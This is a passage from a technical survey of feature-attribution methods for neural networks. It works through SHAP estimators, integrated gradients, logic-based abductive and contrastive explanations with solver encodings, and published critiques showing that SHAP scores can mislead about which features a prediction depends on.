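If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4, and x2 then adds 0. If x2 comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, a contribution of 1/2, and x1 then lowers it to 1, a contribution of −1/4. The SHAP scores are the averages over the two orders:

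φ₁ = (1/4 − 1/4)/2 = 0 and φ₂ = (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4.

They add up to 1/4, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average output of 3/4.

### Estimating the scores

A network with n features has 2ⁿ groups to evaluate. Ancona and colleagues put the limit for exact computation at about 20 to 25 features, but even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. Evaluating a single group also takes a lot of computation, because its value is an average over many inputs. A program usually takes a sample of training examples, called the background data, fills in the absent features from each example in turn, runs the network and averages the outputs. This approximation ignores any correlation between the absent features and the fixed ones.

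Permutation sampling estimates the average over all orders from a random sample. The program draws an order, starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the value. It repeats this for many orders and averages each feature's changes. One pass needs only n + 1 group values and gives a contribution for every feature. The contributions in each pass add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency even if the program uses only one order.

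Individual estimates can still be far off. In the running example, a single order gives either (1/4, 0) or (−1/4, 1/2), and neither is close to the correct (0, 1/4). One remedy is to follow each order with its reverse, which here gives the exact answer after one pair.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the constant φ₀ and scores φᵢ that best predict the values of the groups, by minimising

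Σ w(S) × [φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ − v(S)]².

The outer sum runs over groups, and the inner one over the features in S. The weight of a group is

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With four features, groups of one or three have a weight of 1/4 and groups of two have 1/8. For the empty group and the full group the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The fit must therefore match these two exactly, so φ₀ = v(∅) and the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

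In the running example, this fixes φ₀ at 3/4 and the sum of the scores at 1/4. The two remaining groups have equal weights, so the regression minimises (φ₁ − 1/4)² + (φ₂ − 1/2)². The solution is φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1/4, the same as before.

When the regression includes every group, it returns the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP saves time by using a sample of groups. Rozemberczki and colleagues cite research showing that this introduces a small bias, but the estimates vary much less than those of an unbiased version. Sampling each group together with its complement made the estimates converge about ten times as fast.

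No estimator is best for all data. Chen and colleagues compared several on tree-based models, for which another algorithm can compute the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP with paired groups converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that use more of their samples on features whose contributions vary a lot converged fastest, because many features in such data hardly matter and a few samples are enough to show this.

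### Shortcuts through the network

DeepSHAP is faster than the methods so far, which need only the network's outputs, because it uses the network's internal structure. It computes Shapley values for each small component, such as a single activation function, and converts them into multipliers. It then combines the multipliers from the output back to the input, much as backpropagation combines derivatives. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) handles background data by computing the scores against each background example separately and then averaging them.

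DeepSHAP's weakness is that Shapley values don't obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x1·x2·x3, where all three features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. By symmetry, each should score 1/3. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 and then by x3, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x3 and a quarter to each of the others. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets half the credit instead. The scores therefore depend on how the network is implemented, as they do with DeepLIFT.

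Ancona and colleagues developed a slower alternative, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation. For each group size, it computes the mean and variance of the inputs that random groups of that size would produce, and passes these through the layers instead of single numbers. This takes at most about n² evaluations of the network instead of 2ⁿ. In their tests, it came closer to the true Shapley values than DeepLIFT. It is still an approximation because it assumes that the inputs to each layer are independent.

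### The link to integrated gradients

Integrated gradients are also a kind of Shapley value. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the theory to games with infinitely many players, each of whom has a negligible effect. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into m equal steps and treating every step as a player. Taking the steps in a random order traces a staircase from the baseline to the input. If m is 1, each feature jumps to its final value at once, as in the ordinary Shapley value. As m grows, a random order mixes the features' steps more evenly, and the staircase gets closer to the straight line. For a smooth function, the total Shapley value of each feature's steps then approaches that feature's integrated gradient.

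The two methods can still divide the same total differently. For the function (x1 + x2)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), the output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated gradients give 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, in proportion to their values of 5 and 1. With the same baseline, x1 adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 170, which leaves 46 for x2.

Sundararajan and Najmi slightly prefer the proportional result. They point out that on the straight line from a black image to a photograph, every intermediate input is a darker version of the photograph. Switching features one at a time instead produces unnatural mixtures of black and original pixels. Ancona and colleagues, however, question whether a theory of negligible players suits inputs in which a few features each matter a great deal.

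GradientSHAP builds on this link. Its underlying method, expected gradients, comes from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) sets out the steps: draw a random baseline b from the background data, draw a random point on the line from b to the input x, and multiply the gradient there by x − b. The average over many draws estimates

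E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)], with α uniform between 0 and 1.

The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baselines. With only one baseline, the method estimates integrated gradients.

GradientSHAP doesn't generally converge to SHAP scores. In the running example, let the baseline be any of the four inputs with equal probability. The integrated gradients are (3/2, 0) from the baseline (0, 0), (−1/2, 0) from (0, 1), and (0, 0) from the other two. GradientSHAP converges to their average, (1/4, 0), while the SHAP scores are (0, 1/4). Both sum to 1/4, but GradientSHAP gives all of it to the first feature and SHAP gives all of it to the second. More samples would not remove this difference, because the two methods are based on different games. GradientSHAP also depends on the network's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, which the table of four inputs does not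 specify.

### When repeated runs disagree

Sampling also means that a second run on the same network and input can give different scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They trained five types of model, including two types of neural network, on each of four tabular datasets: German Credit, Diabetes, a large income survey, and the loan dataset Give Me Some Credit. They explained every test case five times with KernelSHAP, and repeated the experiment with permutation sampling.

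Hwang and colleagues tested two sources of randomness separately. In some runs, they kept the trained model and drew new background data, usually 100 examples. In others, they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model from a new random start. Retraining usually caused more disagreement between explanations on the two small datasets, while new background data caused more on the two large ones. Disagreement after retraining may be legitimate because the new model can work differently, but when the model stays the same, disagreement can come only from the explanation procedure.

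The table shows how often KernelSHAP runs disagreed about the same FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, when only the explainer varied.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
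| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The scores themselves changed little. By the usual measure of distance between two lists of numbers, almost no pair of runs differed by more than Hwang and colleagues' reference level for random variation. But when several features have nearly equal scores, a small change can reorder them, and someone who reads only the ranking would then see a different main reason for the same decision.

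Explanations of confident predictions also varied between runs. For one German Credit applicant, the network gave a 94% probability of bad credit. The loan amount ranked from first to sixth across five runs, with scores from 0.018 to 0.088, and no feature reached the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

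The explainer randomly samples both background examples and groups of features, and the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. But Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so the budget of 1,024 groups covers every possible group, and the disagreement there must come from the background data. Raising the background from 100 to 1,600 examples reduced the share of differing top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training examples removed the disagreement. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of the top-three sets still differed with the full training data, because the program could sample only a small part of the 65,536 possible groups.

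Larger samples take time: one KernelSHAP run over the 9,000 test cases in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with 100 background examples, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Summarising the training data by 100 cluster centres gives consistent results with less computation, but it changes the cooperative game whose Shapley values are being estimated. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three features then differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random background samples. Agreement between runs therefore does not show that an estimate is close to its target. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explainer several times and reporting the range of scores and ranks.

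### Interactions

Even exact SHAP scores merge two kinds of effect: what a feature contributes by itself and what it contributes in combination with others. The simple games in the proof of Shapley's theorem separate them. The amount that belongs to a group S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where the sum runs over all groups T within S, including the empty group and S itself. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, call this an AND interaction, because it takes effect only when all the features in S are present. An eye, a nose and a mouth might together raise the score for "dog" by more than the three parts do separately.

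In the running example, fixing x1 alone adds 1/4 to the expected output and fixing x2 alone adds 1/2. Their interaction is 1 − 1 − 5/4 + 3/4 = −1/2. The Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the two inputs, so x1 scores 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 and x2 scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A network with no interaction, in which x1 has no effect and fixing x2 adds 1/4, would get the same scores, so we can't distinguish the two networks from their scores alone.

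Reporting every interaction would restore the missing information, but there are as many interactions as groups. Cheng and colleagues found that most of them are negligible. They divided images into patches and computed the interactions among a limited number of patches. They also included OR interactions, which take effect when any one of the patches is present. On average, about 22 interactions had a noticeable effect in each image of a handwritten digit, and about 46 in each small colour photograph. These interactions reproduced the network's output closely, even when some patches were masked. A list of 46 interactions is still a lot to read, and its contents depend on what replaces a masked patch.

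Shapley methods work for any model that returns a number, including decision trees, which have no useful gradient. They also handle features that can't change gradually. Their scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average output, and the rule for dividing that difference has explicit assumptions. But a score averages a feature's effect over many groups of features, so it doesn't predict what would happen if that feature alone changed in the actual input. The value of a group is also an average. If a group's value is 1, the output might always be 1 when those features are fixed, or it might be 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Fixing the features determines the prediction only in the first case.

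## Logic-based methods: explaining by sufficient sets of features

A logic-based explanation is the claim that a prediction cannot change as long as certain features keep their current values. A program can in principle prove this claim if it is true, and if it is false, some input is a counterexample.

*Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) gives an example of what can happen without a proof. The model is a simple boosted tree (a sum of small decision trees) that sorts animals into seven classes. The score of each class depends on a single question, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

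| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 |

The data list 17 features for each animal. For a pit viper, the model predicts "reptile" with a score of 0.029. Anchors, a well-known tool that looks for a sufficient set by testing altered inputs, explained this prediction by four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. These features are not sufficient, because a toad also lacks hair, milk, teeth and fins, and the model predicts "amphibian" for it. The model never tests two of the four features, hair and teeth.

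The logic-based explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. According to the table, with these values "reptile" scores at least −0.044, even if the animal isn't venomous, and every other class scores −0.054 or less. The remaining 11 features therefore can't change the prediction.

### Two origins

Two groups proposed this idea at about the same time. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class from a graph of how the variables depend on each other. They compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input. One type of explanation they computed from the diagram is a minimal set of features whose current values are sufficient for the classification. Once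 the diagram is built, any prediction can be explained quickly. However, the diagram can be exponentially larger than the classifier, and every type of model needs its own compiler.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) described the model as a set of constraints, without compiling it, and used a general-purpose solver to analyze one prediction at a time. This works in principle for any model that constraints can describe, and they applied it to neural networks. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) notes that the two groups' definitions are equivalent, although one group wrote about prime implicants and the other about abduction.

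### The definitions

Let v be the input whose prediction we want to explain, and let x be any input that the features' domains allow. For a classifier, two predictions agree if they are the same class. For a regression model, we have to choose a tolerance δ, as in *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), and two predictions agree if they differ by at most δ.

A set S of features is a weak abductive explanation if

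for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ.

It is a weak contrastive explanation if

for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S, and |f(x) − f(v)| > δ.

The first definition must hold for every possible input, so one exception shows that S doesn't satisfy it. Later variants cover only inputs that are near v, likely, or present in a sample. The second definition requires just one input, in which only features in S have changed. "Weak" means that S may contain features it doesn't need. An abductive explanation is a weak one that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature, and a contrastive explanation is minimal in the same sense. For the pit viper, feathers alone form a contrastive explanation, because an otherwise identical animal with feathers would count as a bird.

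An abductive explanation is minimal if the prediction is no longer guaranteed once any feature is removed, but a smaller explanation may still exist. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a job and savings. For an applicant with all three, {guarantor} and {job, savings} are both abductive explanations, but {guarantor} is smaller. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls explanations with no removable feature "subset-minimal" and the smallest ones "cardinally minimal".

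### How the two kinds of explanation are connected

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If two of them had no feature in common, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the prediction while every feature in the abductive explanation kept its value, which contradicts the abductive guarantee.

Conversely, if a set S shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, then the features outside S don't contain a complete contrastive explanation. Changing those features can't change the prediction, so S is sufficient. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with, or "hit", every contrastive explanation. The same is true with the two kinds swapped. This relationship is called hitting-set duality, and it goes back to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults.

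The pit viper has six contrastive explanations. Five are single features (feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs), and changing any one of them can alter the prediction. The sixth is {tail, venomous}, because an otherwise identical animal with neither a tail nor venom would be classified as an amphibian, while removing only one of the two does not change the prediction. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each of the six, so it needs the five single features and either the tail or the venom. This gives two abductive explanations, and the one described above uses the tail.

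*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) defines a feature as relevant if it occurs in some explanation of the prediction, and as necessary if it occurs in all of them. The pit viper has seven relevant features. Five are necessary in the abductive explanations, but the tail and the venom are not. The other ten features, including hair and teeth, are irrelevant. Because of duality, one can decide relevance from either abductive or contrastive explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one.

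Necessity is easier to test than relevance. By duality, a feature belongs to every abductive explanation exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction, so a program only has to vary that feature and hold the rest fixed. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, show that necessity can be detected efficiently even in neural networks. A relevant feature may matter only in combination with others, as the pit viper's tail does, so testing features one at a time can miss it.

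### Finding one explanation

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm. It relies on a verifier, a program that either proves a property of a model for a whole range of inputs or finds a counterexample. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the set of all features. It is certainly sufficient, because it leaves nothing free to change.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value in its domain, and keep the other features in the set fixed. Ask the verifier whether the prediction can now change.
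3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, put the feature back. If it proves that the prediction can't change, leave the feature free for good.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

The remaining set is sufficient, because the algorithm frees a feature only when the verifier proves that the remaining fixed features are sufficient. It is also minimal. If the verifier finds a counterexample when the algorithm tries to free feature i, that counterexample remains possible after more features are freed, because fixing fewer features only allows more inputs. The algorithm therefore needs to try each feature only once, so it calls the verifier n times for n features.

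In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) trace this procedure to work from the early 1990s on finding the conflict in a set of incompatible constraints. They add that some researchers see it in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). With small changes, the procedure also finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the prediction can still change.

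Finding a smallest explanation takes more work, and Ignatiev and colleagues use duality to do it. Their algorithm picks a smallest set of features that includes at least one feature changed in each counterexample found so far, and the verifier checks whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the next set must also include at least one feature changed in the new counterexample.

In the loan example, the algorithm might first guess the empty set and get a counterexample in which all three features have changed. It then guesses {job}, but the verifier finds that losing the savings and the guarantor leads to a refusal. The next guess, {savings}, also fails, because losing the job and the guarantor leads to a refusal. The guarantor is the only feature that changed in all three counterexamples, so the algorithm guesses {guarantor}, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. In the worst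 case, the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of features. Even so, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), using contrastive examples is often more efficient than searching directly for a smallest explanation.

### Turning a network into constraints

A verifier can't run a network on every possible input, since there may be infinitely many. It reasons about the network's formula instead. The only difficult part of a ReLU network is the activation function, which behaves differently on either side of zero. Ignatiev and colleagues use an encoding that represents each neuron by three variables: its output y, the amount s by which its input falls below zero, and a switch z that is 1 when the neuron is off and 0 when it is on. For a neuron whose input is the weighted sum t, the constraints are

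t = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0,

if z = 1 then y ≤ 0, and if z = 0 then s ≤ 0.

When the neuron is off, y must be 0, so s = −t. If t = −3, for example, then y = 0 and s = 3. When the neuron is on, s must be 0, so y = t. The constraints therefore reproduce ReLU exactly, and they are all linear apart from the switch.

The solver also gets a constraint for each fixed feature and one that requires the prediction to differ from the original. It then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the fixed features are sufficient. For a given setting of the switches, the problem is linear, so a solver can settle it without checking inputs one by one. But a network with k neurons has up to 2ᵏ settings, so a good solver has to rule out most of them in large groups.

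Ignatiev and colleagues leave out a classifier's softmax step, because converting scores into probabilities doesn't affect which class comes first.

### The running example

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = −1/2 + (3/2)x1 + 2·ReLU(x2 − 2x1), and the prediction to explain is f(1, 1) = 1. With a tolerance of 1/4, a counterexample is an input whose output is below 3/4 or above 5/4. The constraints for the network are

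x2 − 2x1 = y − s, with y, s and z as above,

output = −1/2 + (3/2)x1 + 2y.

The deletion algorithm starts with {1, 2} and tries to free feature 1 while keeping x2 at 1. The solver finds x1 = 0, which makes the neuron's input 1. Then y = 1, s = 0 and z = 0, so the output is −1/2 + 2 = 3/2. This is above 5/4, so the algorithm puts feature 1 back into the set.

Next the algorithm frees feature 2, keeping x1 at 1. The neuron's input is now x2 − 2, which is −2 or −1. If the switch were 0, s would be 0 and y would be negative, which the constraints forbid. The switch must therefore be 1, which makes y = 0 and the output −1/2 + 3/2 = 1. No counterexample exists, so feature 2 stays free.

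The result is {1}, the only abductive explanation. Any sufficient set must contain feature 1, because changing that feature alone can change the prediction, and {1} is already sufficient. For the same reason, {1} is the only contrastive explanation. Feature 1 is necessary and feature 2 is irrelevant. The SHAP scores for this prediction were 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

The choice of tolerance can change the explanations. All tolerances below 1/2 give the same explanations, including a tolerance of 0, which is the strict equality that Létoffé and colleagues use. At exactly 1/2, an output of 3/2 counts as the same prediction as 1, and only f(0, 0) = −1/2 still differs. Either feature is then sufficient by itself, so {1} and {2} are both abductive explanations, and the only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}. The larger tolerance has made feature 2 relevant, although the network is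 the same. With a tolerance of 3/2 or more, every output counts as the same prediction, so the empty set is sufficient.

### Explanations that are too long or too narrow

Real explanations are often much longer. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. The table shows the number of features in the explanations for five of these datasets.

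| Dataset | Features | Shortest and longest subset-minimal explanation | Average, subset-minimal | Average, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US House | 16 | 3–11 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 3–9 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Heart disease (heart-statlog) | 13 | 3–13 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 6–19 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Glass | 9 | 4–9 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Over all 12 datasets, a subset-minimal explanation contained 60.5% of the features on average. For some patients in the medical datasets, it contained every feature, so it gave no information beyond the input itself. Searching for the smallest explanation reduced the average share only slightly, from about 58% to 53% on the nine datasets where the search finished in time.

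Images are harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel images. An average explanation contained 63.9% of the pixels, or about 500, which is too many for a person to take in.

One reply is that the length is informative. If an explanation is minimal, freeing any of its features lets the prediction change, and a shorter list would hide this. The explanations for the digit 1 also had to include some blank pixels outside the digit, because the strokes of a 1 often lie within the area that a 3 covers, and those pixels have to stay blank to rule out a 3. This reply is weaker if the counterexamples are images that nobody would draw, since the length then reflects inputs that don't matter in practice. Researchers have responded with definitions that exclude unrealistic inputs or allow a small probability of error.

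Bassan and colleagues argue that conditions are still easier to use than scores, because they directly show what is enough for a prediction or what would change it. They cite experiments in which people predicted a model's behaviour better with such explanations than with additive scores. Some of that evidence comes from Anchors, whose rules are short and carry no strict guarantee, so it supports the use of conditions in general more than explanations with hundreds of features.

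An abductive explanation can also be too narrow. If age is a feature, the explanation might require it to be exactly 25, so it wouldn't apply to a person aged 26. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each single value with the largest set of values that keeps the guarantee. Suppose both features in the running example could take any value from 0 to 1. The plain explanation x1 = 1 would then widen to x1 ≥ 5/6, because the neuron is off for all such inputs and the output stays between 3/4 and 1.

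### Many explanations for one prediction

The pit viper has two abductive explanations because either its tail or its venom can replace the other. A prediction with ten separate pairs like this would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abductive explanations, since each must include one feature from every pair. The deletion algorithm returns only one explanation, and which one depends on the order in which it tries the features. For the pit viper, it drops whichever of the tail and venom it tries first and keeps the other.

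On images, the order in which the algorithm tries to drop pixels can determine what the explanation looks like. When Ignatiev and colleagues went row by row from the top left corner, the algorithm dropped the upper part of the digit and kept the lower part. The result was correct, but it gave no reasonable hint of why the network classified the digit as a 3. Starting with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave different explanations of the same prediction. A user can choose whichever order makes the result easiest to understand, but an organisation could also choose an order that drops an embarrassing feature whenever another can replace it.

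A program can explain a prediction more fully by listing more than one abductive explanation, or all of them if there are few enough. It can also list the contrastive explanations, which are sometimes far fewer. The prediction with ten pairs, for example, has 1,024 abductive explanations but only ten contrastive ones. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can find all contrastive explanations for a decision tree in polynomial time, which isn't true of the abductive ones. There is no comparably fast method for neural networks.

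A user can instead ask about one particular feature. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the example of a bank that turns down a loan application, where it would be crucial to know whether gender occurs in any explanation of the refusal. A test for relevance determines this without listing every explanation, and its result doesn't depend on the order in which an algorithm tries the features. Other researchers combine all the explanations into a score for each feature.

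### Bugs in explainer software

The guarantees of logic-based explanations hold only if the software that computes them is correct. In *PyXAI* (2024), Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues describe a Python library that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. The library uses the model itself to generate explanations, which they believe ensures that the explanations are faithful. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva checked the library's output and reported some incorrect explanations and many more that were not minimal.

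PyXAI's developers replied on their website, in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, and confirmed one bug. A random forest predicts by a vote among its trees, and PyXAI had applied the wrong rule to tied votes, which made some explanations incorrect. The developers fixed the bug and said that such cases seem to be infrequent.

They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model approves a medicine for a patient who is over 5 and at most 30, or who is over 5 and hasn't had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the definitions given earlier allow only one abductive explanation, {age}, since an age of exactly 25 guarantees approval. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions that the trees test, and it finds two, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and not vaccinated". The vaccine explanation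 isn't minimal by the earlier definition, because it mentions the vaccine unnecessarily. But it also covers an unvaccinated patient of 40, which "age = 25" does not. A doctor who knows that children shouldn't have the medicine could also see from "over 5" that the model is wrong.

This is a good defence against the charge that the explanations were not minimal, but it works less well for two contrastive explanations that were wrong. The developers say that these errors don't occur if PyXAI takes account of a "domain theory", which states how the conditions are connected (for example, anyone over 30 is also over 5). The guarantee therefore depended on whether the user had included this theory.

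PyXAI's *Release Notes* record a later error of another kind. XGBoost, a program for training boosted trees, had changed how it stores a constant it adds to every prediction. PyXAI misread this constant in the newer versions, so it was in effect explaining a slightly different model, and gave incorrect predictions and explanations.

Ignatiev points out that solvers can write out their proofs for an independent program to check. This protects against a faulty solver, but it would not have caught the XGBoost error, because the proof only shows that the explanation follows from the constraints, and the constraints were wrong. A simple additional test is to run the real model on many inputs that fit the explanation. If the prediction ever changes, the explanation is false, though passing the test doesn't prove it true. PyXAI doesn't handle neural networks, but an explainer for networks also has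 to translate a model into constraints and could make the same kind of mistake.

### No magnitudes

Like integrated gradients, abductive and contrastive explanations depend only on a network's outputs, not on its internal formula. They therefore identify features that are enough to guarantee a prediction, or to change it, but do not show how the network combines them.

It also leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose the factor in front of the ReLU in the running example were 200 instead of 2. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 would then raise the output from 1 to 199.5 instead of to 1.5, but {1} would still be the only abductive and the only contrastive explanation. The explanation would also be the same if the output fell instead of rising. The size of a change matters only in whether it exceeds the tolerance. A user who also sees the solver's counterexample learns one altered input and its output,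 but not whether other changes would have a larger effect.

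## Do attribution scores show which features a prediction depends on?

For the prediction f(1, 1) = 1 in the running example, the only abductive explanation is {1}. As long as x1 stays at 1, changing x2 cannot change the output. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. Anyone who reads these scores as measures of importance will conclude that the prediction depends on x2 and not on x1. Xuanxiang Huang, João Marques-Silva and colleagues have argued since 2023 that such cases discredit SHAP scores. A separate group has proved a theorem about what SHAP and integrated gradients both fail to reveal.

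### The charge against SHAP scores

Marques-Silva's *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states the argument's premise that if Shapley values capture the relative importance of features, there should be "a tight connection" between the scores and the features that logic-based explanations select. The critics therefore check each score against whether the feature is relevant, meaning that it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. They consider a score misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. The running example has both kinds of misleading score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the score furthest from zero.

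These faults arise because SHAP scores average over inputs that have no bearing on the prediction. For example, a classifier with three yes/no features might output 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if all three features are 0, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But when no other feature is fixed, fixing x3 at 1 rules out the all-zero input and lowers the expected output from 3/8 to 1/4. Once x1 or x2 is fixed at 1, fixing x3 does not change the expected output. Feature 3 therefore has a SHAP score of 1/3 × (−1/8) = −1/24, while features 1 and 2 each score 1/3.

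The damage in this case is slight, because the two features that matter still rank far above the third. Létoffé and colleagues prove that worse cases exist. For any number of yes/no features from four upwards, some classifier gives an irrelevant feature the score with the largest absolute value. For any even number from four upwards, some classifier gives a relevant feature a score of 0 and an irrelevant one a nonzero score. These proofs do not show how common such classifiers are. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which contains an earlier proof of this kind, lists the distribution of such functions as a topic for future research.

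### From class labels to smooth functions

Some of the early examples were easy to object to because they treated class labels as numbers. In one that Létoffé and colleagues still use, the classes are 0, 1, 4 and 7. The only relevant feature gets a score of 0, while the two irrelevant ones get 0.08 and −0.5. If the labels stand for categories such as animals, averaging them is meaningless, and renumbering the classes would change every score. Regression models avoid this problem because their outputs are real quantities.

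The running example, with α = 1/4, belongs to a family of regression models that differ only in the constant α. The expected output is 1 − α with no feature fixed, 1 with x1 fixed and 1 + α with x2 fixed. Feature 1 therefore contributes α if it comes first and −α if it comes second, so its score is 0 for every α. Feature 2 scores α. Increasing α can therefore make the score of feature 2, which is irrelevant, arbitrarily large, while the score of feature 1, which is relevant, stays at 0.

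Few models have only four possible inputs, so Létoffé and colleagues built one whose features can take any value from −1/2 to 3/2. Its output is x1 if x1 is at least 1/2. Otherwise, it is x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 1/2 and x2 − 2 if it is less. At (1, 1), the SHAP score is 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2, although again only feature 1 is relevant.

This function jumps at x1 = 1/2, and many practical models don't jump. The next example is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers value this property because it limits how far a tiny alteration can move a prediction. Both features now range from 0 to 2, and with α = 1/4 the formulas simplify to these:

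| Region | Output | Average output in the region |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | x1 | 1/2 |
| x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 2x1 − 1 | 2 |
| x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ 1 | x1 − 7(1 − x1)(x2 − 1) | −5/4 |
| x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 | 2x1 − 1 − (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) | 7/4 |

The output averages 3/4 over all four regions. If x1 is fixed at 1, the output is always 1, and if x2 is fixed at 1, it averages 5/4. These are the same group values as in the running example, so the SHAP scores at (1, 1) are again 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2.

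The function still has creases along x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, where it has no derivative. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to remove them. In a very narrow strip around each crease, they replace the function with polynomials that join the rest smoothly, keep the output at 1 wherever x1 is 1, and preserve the average, so the SHAP scores don't change. Polynomials of high enough degree can meet these conditions and make the function differentiable any chosen number of times, though the sketch gives no explicit formula.

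This criticism of SHAP scores therefore still applies when the model is smooth. But the smooth examples also show that a feature can be irrelevant at one input and matter at inputs close to it. In the Lipschitz model, x2 has no effect over its whole range only if x1 is exactly 1. At x1 = 0.9, raising x2 from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Even with a tolerance of 0.2, fixing x1 is enough only if x1 lies between about 0.97 and 1.2. So x2 matters to someone who wants to know how the model behaves near (1, 1).

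### Two meanings of "no influence"

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the defence that SHAP scores and relevance measure different things, so a mismatch between them proves nothing. Huang and Marques-Silva write that they would be mystified if the scores had some meaning under which they did not mislead people. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced Shapley values to the field and claimed that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

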